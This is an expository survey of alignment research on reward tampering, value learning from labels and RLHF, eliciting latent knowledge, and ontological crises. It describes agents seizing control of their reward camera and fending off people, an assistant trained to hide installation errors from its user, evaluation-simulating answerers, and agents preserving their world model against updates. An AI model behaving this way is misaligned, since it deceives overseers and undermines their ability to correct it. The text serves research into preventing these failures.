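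Instrumental rewards have trouble with cases in which the agent is destroyed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot observes the same blank forever after its destruction, every way of being destroyed is the same instrumental state, so the reward can't depend on whether the person survived. Kosoy could allow unobservable rewards again, but the agent would lose its guarantee of learning. Kosoy prefers to add an external advisor who already knows which irreversible actions are worth taking, since the robot can't find out by trying them.

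## Can an agent learn which states it is meant to value?

A utility function on states keeps an agent from pursuing sensor readings for their own sake only once someone has decided which states it should value. In Hibbard's approach, the designer specifies these states in advance, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for a goal as vague as making people happy. The alternative is to teach the agent, for example with rewards or labelled examples. The agent receives this teaching through its sensors, so it has to infer from a signal what the signal refers to. It might conclude that the signal refers only to the signal itself, in which case it would have a utility function on states but would value the state of its own reward channel.

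### The world or the signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that no observation can refute this conclusion. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes the worry that the designer might measure the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number in the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what produces its reward, and two models fit everything it has seen:

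- On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box.
- On the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same rewards. Each new reward then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so an agent that starts out favouring the distal model nine to one still favours it nine to one after a million rewards.

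The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model in favour of the distal one, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Experiments could only favour models that tie reward to something even closer to the agent, such as the number sent down a wire. An agent convinced of the distal model would try to improve the world, but one convinced of the proximal model does best by controlling what the camera sees and making sure that nobody can interfere.

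Whether the agent would run the test depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose the guard in the vault earns a daily reward that averages 0.8 for honest guarding, and would earn 1 by putting a picture over the lens if the proximal model is true. If running the test forfeits a full day's reward and the guard gives the proximal model a credence of p, testing is worthwhile when p × 0.2 × N is greater than 1, where N is the number of days left. At a credence of 1%, more than 500 days must remain. At a credence of one in a billion with five days left, the expected gain is a billionth of a day's reward. Cohen uses similar figures as an example of when an agent shouldn't run the test.

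Cohen and colleagues rest their conclusion on six assumptions. The exceptions in the right-hand column come from the interview.

| The agent… | Where this may fail |
|---|---|
| forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | An agent trained for one narrow task may do it well without asking where reward comes from |
| plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't, but thinks ordinary progress would produce agents that do |
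| doesn't start out heavily biased toward the distal model | A chess program probably does |
| can experiment cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards loses too much by experimenting |
| has enough options that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent that can only move chess pieces may have no such plan |
| would win against people who tried to stop it | An agent only slightly more capable than people might lose |

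Much of the dispute is about the bias toward the distal model. If an agent uses AIXI's prior and the proximal model is 20 bits longer than the distal one, the proximal model starts with about a millionth of the distal model's weight. The guard would then need more than five million days to make the test worthwhile. Cohen thinks the gap is large in chess, because a model of the game alone is far simpler than a model of a planet with a computer running the game. But an agent that works in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so its proximal model is only slightly longer than its distal one.

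One of the interviewers suggested training the agent out of the mistake by holding up the paper a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this correction must also reach the agent through some channel. If the trainer presses a button to cancel a reward, the proximal model still fits with one added exception, that the reward equals the number the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

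Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a different objection, that training selects agents by their reward but need not make them want reward. The interviewer compares this to breeding the best of ten dogs, none of which learns that there was a contest. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what counts as success in each game, so it has to learn this from some observation, such as the score, and it could tamper with that observation.

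This answer shows that such an agent must use the score as evidence, but not that it must value a score it got by cheating. A person can read the score to learn what a game is about and still see no point in editing it. Cohen would describe that person as convinced of the distal model. He accepts that an agent could be convinced of it too, but says the agent would need an enormous bias toward that model. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which biases training produces, and the formal argument can't settle that.

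### A learner that may not tamper

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning had already proposed a way to keep an agent from tampering with the rewards it learns from. In their model, a principal, such as a chess referee, looks at the state s and issues a reward u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The state also includes the condition of the agent's sensors, which may change the reward before the agent receives it, much as Ring and Orseau's delusion box does.

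The agent has two ways to predict a reward:

- B(r | s) is its probability of *receiving* the reward r in state s, whatever its sensors do to the signal.
- C(r | s) is its probability that the true utility function *assigns* the value r to s. The agent starts with a weight C(u) for each candidate utility function u, and adds up the weights of the candidates for which u(s) = r.

When a reward arrives, the agent discards every candidate that disagrees with it and rescales the rest, which gives the updated weights C(u | s, r). Like Dewey's value learner, it then judges an action by the utility function it expects to believe in afterward:

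V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and candidates. On its own this changes nothing. Every candidate that survives the reward r assigns r to the state, so the average of u(s) over the survivors is just r, and the agent maximizes reward as before.

In one of the paper's examples, a chess program is unsure what its referee wants. It assigns credence 2/3 to the utility function u₁, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to u₂, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, only u₂ fits the reward. The program can foresee this, so it expects that doing so would lead it to conclude that losing was good.

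| Action | Probability of receiving 1, by B | Probability that losing or the neutral result is worth 1, by C | Value V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral result, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the last row, B and C differ. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Under this rule, the chess program can't fix its sensor, and of the two remaining actions it prefers the one with the neutral result.

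Their theorem is that an agent under this constraint has no incentive to wirehead. The proof takes the average of the updated weight of a candidate u over the rewards the agent might receive. Bayes' rule gives C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), so

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

The constraint makes B(r | s) and C(r | s) equal, so they cancel. What remains is C(u) · Σᵣ C(r | s, u), and that sum is 1 because each candidate assigns exactly one value to each state. The average is therefore C(u), and the agent's formula becomes

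V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action that it expects to push its beliefs toward a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed a closely related principle, the conservation of expected ethics.

An agent that used the last formula from the start would never learn if C(u) stayed fixed. If the agent updated C(u) after each reward, it would have the usual reason to protect its current utility function from the next update. The constrained agent avoids both problems because it judges by the beliefs it will have after learning.

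The constraint also has a practical advantage, because it only requires the agent to compare two of its own probabilities. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the part of a neural network that represents a doctored sensor.

The constraint can still miss some kinds of tampering. Suppose the chess program loses and swaps the sign of its reward. It then expects to receive 1 with probability 2/3, while C gives 1/3, so the constraint forbids the swap. If the program had given u₁ and u₂ equal credence, both probabilities would be 1/2 and the constraint would allow the swap. The program would gain nothing from it, but would learn the opposite of what the referee meant. Everitt and Hutter assume here that an agent won't tamper without a reason, since tampering usually takes effort it could spend on something else.

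An experiment with the design used a toy model with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. The sensor could be accurate, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agents could move to any state. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, the only states that passed the constrained agent's test had accurate sensors.

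The theorem requires a B and a C that agree wherever the sensors work, and the designer has to obtain both. Everitt and Hutter start from B and a few states in which the designer is sure that the sensors work. In each of those states, B(r | s) must equal the total weight of the candidates that assign r to s, which gives linear equations for the unknown weights. In the toy model, each of these states supplies at most seven equations, one per reward, so ten unknown weights need at least two states, and two well-chosen states turned out to be enough.

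That procedure runs into Cohen's problem if the candidates are too similar. Let u₁ value the diamond and u₂ value a picture of a diamond reaching the agent. They assign the same number to every honest state, so the equations can determine only their combined weight. If u₁ gets any of that weight, the constraint forbids taping the lens, because the agent is certain to receive 1 in a taped, empty vault, but C gives that reward only the weight of u₂. The agent therefore can't run the experiment that would refute the distal model, and any doubt it starts with remains. The constraint can't create that doubt, so if the designer's method happens to give all the weight to u₂, B and C agree about the taped vault and the agent is free to tape.

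The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether it extends to longer sequences of actions and rewards, and how well it holds when B and C agree only approximately, as they would in any agent that learned both from data. Everitt and Hutter expect a similar construction to work for agents that learn from a person's behaviour or advice, which have the same incentive to manipulate what they observe.

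### Whatever the trainers labelled

Demski considers moving the classifier to the agent's world model to stop the bridge-building agent from satisfying it with a video. *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls this approach model-utility learning. The agent first learns a model that predicts its observations well, without reference to any goal. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. If the agent later thinks of a new trick with a television, it should reject the trick because its model represents a screen and no bridge.

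The labels, however, come from people, and the agent's model may represent those people too. The classifier could therefore learn that a bridge is *a situation that people recorded and labelled as a bridge while training this system*. Demski means the labels people actually gave, not the ones they would give if asked. This hypothesis fits every training example by definition, so the designer can't refute it by adding another negative example. A counterexample would have to be a situation that the trainers both did and did not label as a bridge.

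Mistakes in the labels favour the hypothesis "whatever the trainers labelled as a bridge" over the hypothesis "a bridge". Suppose that 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, and that the agent allows for an error rate of 1%. The hypothesis "a bridge" then gives the observed labels a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 2⁻⁸¹. The hypothesis about what the trainers labelled gives them a probability of 1. If the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit of length, this hypothesis could be 80 bits longer than "a bridge" and still be more probable given the labels.

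If the labels are perfect, the two hypotheses fit equally well and the agent learns the simpler one, which may well be "a bridge". Demski's argument therefore shows that labelled examples can't prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal, not that it will learn it. An agent with the wrong goal would have no reason to build a bridge that nobody recorded. One commenter on the essay imagined such an agent looking for stimuli powerful enough to make a person include them among the examples.

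Demski's tentative remedy is to have people classify imaginary cases, including some from worlds in which nobody evaluates bridges. A stone bridge in a deserted world is still a bridge, though nobody in that world has labelled it. A real person has labelled the *description* of that world, but the label isn't part of the world itself, so the rival hypothesis can't depend on it if the classifier's only input is the state of the imaginary world.

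For this to work, the agent has to describe states of its model in terms that people understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box". If a description doesn't mention that the bridge is cardboard, the person will label it a bridge, and the agent will learn that label for a state the person never had in mind.

### Judges who see only part of the state

The same thing can happen without imaginary cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what it learns if the people see only part of what happened. In their model the agent sees the whole state, while the evaluator sees an observation o and forms a belief b(s | o) about the sequence of states s behind it. If G(s) is the true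 value of that sequence to the evaluator, its apparent value is

Ĝ(o) = Σₛ b(s | o) · G(s)

The evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is β times the difference between the apparent value of o and that of o′. The parameter β measures how reliably the evaluator picks what looks better. If β is 1 and the difference is 2, the probability is about 88%.

With enough comparisons, standard RLHF recovers Ĝ up to a constant. But it assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats Ĝ as the value of the states themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF learns a utility function on states that gives the same value to any two state sequences the evaluator can't tell apart. An agent that maximizes this function is formally state-based, but in practice its utility depends on the evaluator's observations rather than its own.

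Lang and colleagues prove that this leads to one of two kinds of bad behaviour. Let J be a policy's true average value and J′ its apparent average value. The two differ by the evaluator's average overestimate E⁺ and average underestimate E⁻:

J′ = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy that only looks best has a higher J′ and a lower J than a truly best policy that doesn't look best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. It must therefore increase the evaluator's overestimates, reduce the underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimates that makes the policy look better "deceptive inflation", and a reduction in underestimates that comes at the expense of true value "overjustification". *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) combines the two into a single evaluation error, and notes that an inferior policy can look optimal only if the error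 favours it by enough to offset its loss in true value.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the log its user reads. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3, and not trying 0. When the log doesn't mention the software, the user believes with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and with probability 1 − p that it never tried.

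| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3p = 2 − 1.5p |

Hiding errors looks better whenever p is below 2/3. A trusting user therefore teaches the assistant to hide its failures, even though nobody rewarded deception as such. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of this example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their formula predicted.

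A user who is too suspicious causes overjustification. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces long logs that the user dislikes reading. If the user tends to assume that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the long logs. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

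### What do an evaluator's choices reveal?

A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them by inferring the apparent values behind the evaluator's choices, then looking for true values that would produce them. When the evaluator sees everything, the choices determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. Lang and colleagues show that when the evaluator sees only part of the state, the choices may leave a further ambiguity. G could also differ by any change that some reward function on states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible observation.

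In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden. Suppose the user thinks both cases are equally likely after a success, and the user's choices imply that a success is worth 4 on average. Those choices are consistent with valuing both kinds of success at 4, but also with valuing a success at −92 when error-hiding is off and 100 when it is on. A system that learned the second set of values would routinely hide errors, and further comparisons of the same kind would never correct it. No ambiguity remains in the example with the long logs.

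Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account, using four simulated cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The other version found it in three cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also explains the one failure. Without ambiguity, slightly wrong assumptions about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only slightly wrong values.

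This method is demanding because the designer has to know what the evaluator believes about whole sequences of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make it more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of a few features. They describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, and training can then reward real grasping.

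Suppose an evaluator cares about grasping the ball and about knocking things over, and rates a run by adding up the values of the features it seems to have. The evaluator gives 5 to a run that seems to contain only a grasp, and 3 to one that seems to contain both. Grasping must then be worth 5 and knocking things over −2. The designer can now give −2 to a run in which the hand misses the ball and knocks something over, even if the evaluator would have been fooled into giving it 3. If the evaluator had only ever seen runs that seemed to contain both features, the designer would know only that the two values add up to 3. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

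Nobody has a list of the features that people use, but Lang and Forré show that a different set of features can be used instead if a linear translation maps it to the person's own features and is consistent with what the person believes about each observation. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest looking for such a set inside a large pretrained model.

### Asking the agent

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that this need for translation is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. People value things they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness of strangers, so human values take as input the hidden variables of a person's own world model. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, the answer depends on the person's *estimates* of those variables, and the AI might conclude that people don't mind a genocide as long as it stays out of the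 news. To do better, it has to find what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to the variables in the person's model. Some variables may correspond to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. When a variable does correspond to something, we still need an account of what makes that the right match, which is a question for theories of reference.

An evaluator who can't see the whole state might instead ask the agent about the rest. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its trainers can't check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the AI's own model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose a diamond is kept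 in a vault and someone has put tape over the camera lens. If the AI's model represents the diamond as gone, a direct translator reports that it is gone, while a human simulator reports that it is still there because a person looking at the camera's picture would believe so.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value under the agent's own model, given its observations. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An agent can therefore do well in training either by answering honestly or by predicting that guess, a policy they call the "evaluation simulator".

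Whether training produces a simulator depends on the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator is wrong about 2% of the training questions, in a way the agent can predict, a simulator earns full marks while an agent that knows the truth and reports it earns 98%. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent capable enough to find the optimal policy under all conditions will then be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, honest and simulated answers earn the same marks, so training that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce either kind. Their example is a program that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the program might have learned to predict the engineer, and it would then approve code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

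The second theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not that it probably will. It does not rule out training that favours honest agents for some reason other than their behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from tools that inspect a model's internals as one thing to try. They also simplify the problem by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning in the agent's model. Without that assumption, they write, it is hard even to define an honest answer, and Wentworth's problem starts from this difficulty.

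*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to give training such a preference. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model each time how good the oversight is, and at deployment asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This is meant to teach the model how answers change as oversight improves, so that it can extend the trend. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the examples alone can't determine how the model will extend the trend.

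There is some evidence that language models can at least report their beliefs consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then checked how much of this could be recovered by asking the model once for a probability. For the best models, the single answer accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. This is encouraging for asking an agent about a hidden state. However, the paper inferred the beliefs from the model's own outputs, so a model that consistently simulated an evaluator could score just as well.

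## What happens when the agent's model is wrong or is replaced?

If a utility function is defined on an agent's model, it can fail when engineers replace the model or the agent learns a better one, because the new model may lack a variable that the function uses. Peter de Blanc (2011) named this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in terms of which an agent models its environment. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The agent can still predict outcomes, but it can no longer tell how good they are.

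An agent whose utility depends only on its percepts, such as AIXI, never faces this crisis, because its sensors deliver the same kinds of signal whatever theory it uses to explain them. De Blanc still rejected percept-based utility, because a reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever issues the reward. He proposed instead that the designer write a utility function for a simple model that people understand, then use a general procedure to translate it into any other model the agent might adopt.

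### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc works through the example of an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places in a row. The agent can step left or right, but stepping into an end wall doesn't move it. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. Intuitively, it should still stand at the right end, though de Blanc grants that one could, at a stretch, want it to stand one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

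Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. A new state s then gets the average of the old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) · U₀(s₀)

where the sum runs over the old states s₀. The procedure also needs a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state. The best maps are those that minimize

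Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. The first term translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The second compares the observations that the two models predict. The remaining terms make the same comparisons starting from the old model. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which would make the matrices the wrong size. His verbal description gives the terms above.)

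The observation terms match the ends of the two corridors. If φ translated the new right end as the old third place, the old model would assign zero probability to seeing the right end there, and the divergence would be infinite. The places between the ends all look alike, so only the movement terms can distinguish them. For example, a step to the right from the new fourth place leads to the right end, as it does from the old third place.

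De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing program ten times from random starting points, and it found several local optima. The best run gave the map in the table. The first utility column is de Blanc's result, and the other two apply the same map to different goals.

| New place | Old place it translates to | Goal: the right end | Goal: the second place from the left | Goal: one point per step from the left end |
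|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent that wants to be at the right end still goes there, as intuition suggests. The last column is more doubtful. The right end is now four steps from the left end but is still worth only 3 points, as if the goal had been to cover as much of the corridor as possible. The designer might have meant that or the number of steps. The two goals were the same in the old corridor, so we can't tell from the old model which one to keep.

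De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this is true only of the old places. They return to themselves at least 85% of the time, while the new middle place does so only 28% of the time, because four states can't keep five places distinct.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, or if the two models use time steps of different lengths.

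The criterion can also carry a confusion from the old model into a better one. Suppose the guard's old model of the vault has two states, "diamond" and "empty", and its new model adds a glass copy that looks the same as the diamond on camera. In the old model, only "diamond" produces that picture, so the observation term favors a φ that translates "glass copy" as "diamond". The copy then gets a utility of 1, the same as the real diamond, even though the new model distinguishes the two.

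### Which concepts survive a change of model?

People have kept track of what they value through many changes of physical theory. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, of things like tables and chairs, so a new theory of atoms leaves it intact. They also want to know what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes radically.

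*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model has its own hidden variable that mediates between the observations, meaning that anyone who knew the variable would learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work out its value.

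They prove that a natural latent in one model is a function of the hidden variable in the other model, whatever that variable is. The natural latent's value can be recovered from either observation, so it is part of what the observations have in common. The other model's hidden variable must account for everything they have in common, so it must determine this value too. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The other model might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so a concept that is certain to carry over must be recoverable from each of them alone.

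Temperature is one of their examples. Any two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no further information about the other. De Blanc's agent could therefore expect to find temperature in its quantum model, as long as both models predict the same measurements on the two chunks.

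Such conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem allows for small errors. In one calculation, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side is more common in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

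The choice of observations matters as much as the choice of concept. For the guard, X₁ could be the camera's picture and X₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond. If each reliably shows whether the diamond is there, its presence is a natural latent, and any new model that explains both observations must encode it. If X₁ and X₂ are two pictures from the same camera, they share only what is in front of the lens, which may be tape instead of the diamond.

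The theorem helps less when designers replace a model because it predicted badly, since it applies only to observations about which the old and new models agree. It also shows only that a translation exists, so the agent or its designers still have to find it.

### One belief in two codes

Changing an agent's model can reverse its goal even if the old and new models encode the same beliefs. Everitt and colleagues imagine one model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another that represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A belief-based reward function takes these numbers as input, so if the agent switches from the first model to the second, the same function encourages the opposite behaviour, although the environment has not changed. The agent might cause such a switch by tampering with its model, but ordinary further training could also cause it.

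Let state 1 be "the diamond is present", and let the reward be the first of the two numbers. After the switch, a guard that is 90% sure it has the diamond gets a reward of 0.1, which it can raise to almost 1 by throwing the diamond away.

Whether the agent resists the switch depends on how it plans. The realistic agent described earlier predicts what its future self will do and judges the result by its present standards. According to Claim 8 of the 2021 paper, such an agent may have a reason to preserve its model. Everitt and colleagues say only "may" because they reason from causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

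Suppose a new model would raise the guard's chance of keeping the diamond from 0.8 to 0.9, but has its numbers in the opposite order. The realistic guard predicts that its successor would throw the diamond away, so it values the new model at about 0 and rejects it. If the designers also rewrite the reward function to match, the guard values the new model at 0.9 and accepts it.

Claim 9 concerns the agent that plans as though its current model will also govern its later actions. It has no incentive to influence which model it will have, so it doesn't interfere with further training. But it accepts the reversed model as readily as a good one, and with the reversed model it throws the diamond away. Its designers therefore have to do all the work of translation. This is at least possible in principle because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent that leaves its model alone keeps a stable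 relationship between states of the world and its beliefs about them, which a reward function could learn to interpret.

An agent of the kind Hibbard proposed can match its specification to each new model, so it can handle a change in the order of the numbers as long as it finds the right match each time.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is "private", meaning that the model and the agent's beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions.

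### Hair dryers and hard delusion boxes

In his 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that a model-based utility function requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one "will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading". His example is that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. On this view, model error is a general hazard rather than a special flaw of model-based utility, since a reward maximizer that made the same mistake would fare no better.

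Some errors do resemble wireheading, however. Demski divides the delusion box, like wireheading, into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is a box that the agent's model represents correctly, like the tape over the guard's lens, and a model-based utility function solves it. The hard problem is that no model of the real world is perfect, so the agent will fail to recognize some deceptions. If the guard's model represents a good hologram as a diamond, the guard may install a hologram and sincerely expect to have a diamond.

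The utility function can also assign the wrong value to what a correct model represents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in the computer game NetHack that received the reward for reaching its goal by taking in-game drugs and hallucinating that it had reached it.

The error in Hibbard's pistol example is an accident, because the person does not seek it out. But a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, so if its model badly overrates even a few plans, the search tends to find them. Suppose honest guarding is worth 0.8, and the guard also considers some worthless plans, each of which the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rating at 1. With no change in the model's accuracy, the chance that the guard prefers a worthless plan rises from about 10% with 100 such plans to 63% with 1,000, and is nearly 100% with 10,000.

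### Experiments with learned world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found this effect in planners that use learned world models. In the task they studied most closely, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall to reach a place shown in a picture. The world model predicts a compressed description of the scene after each block of five actions, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the description of the goal. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 action sequences and keeps the best 30, then samples the next round around those. The planner's goal is therefore a function of its model's predicted states, and it receives no reward to tamper with.

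Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round of the search. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the plans kept getting better according to the model. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved, typically because it ended on the wrong side of the wall while the model predicted that it had reached the goal.

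The main cause was an error in the training data. The pictures showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far an action would move the agent. The search then found oversized actions that exploited the mistake. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%. The original model had passed the usual accuracy test, so its designers would have had little reason to suspect an error.

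The predicted cost of a plan, which the planner minimizes, was almost useless for telling plans that would fail from plans that would work. The predicted endings didn't help either, because they looked realistic. One would expect this, since the search had selected plans for how good their predicted outcomes were.

A different kind of check did help. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to work out, from two successive predicted states, the sum of the actions between them. The planner penalized any plan whose actions didn't add up to that sum. This raised success from 39% to 76% without any change to the world model. An ensemble of five world models, with a penalty for disagreement among them, reached 61%. These results bear on Hibbard's agent, which plans with a single model and so has no independent check on its predictions.

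Seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%. The check did not significantly improve the success rate in those six cases, and in one of them the rate fell from 67% to 52%.

Training inside a model can go wrong in the same way. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), Kieto trained a policy to play a team battle game entirely inside a learned simulation and tested it in the real game. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then collapsed to between zero and eight within a few updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulation tracked the collapse. The policy was learning to stop fighting in the real game because the simulation gave it too much reward for gathering experience safely.

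Kieto's simulation was accurate on the games it had learned from, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times the actual number of destroyed towers. Pursuing a goal changes which situations an agent meets and leads it towards those where the model overestimates its success, so a test on old data can miss the errors that matter most. Retraining the simulation on the policy's latest real games brought the predicted number of towers to within 16% of the actual number and raised the win rate in the real game by 9.2 percentage points. Kieto also kept the policy close to the version that had done best in the real game, which prevented the collapses. The final policy won 70% of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also won none when it played against itself.

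### Can a designer rule out exploitable errors?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. A model T′ is exploitable relative to the true dynamics T if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J is the expected total reward of a policy. If guarding is really better than installing a hologram, but the guard's model ranks the hologram higher, the model is exploitable. When the agent may choose from all policies, including those that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true dynamics do or rates them all the same.

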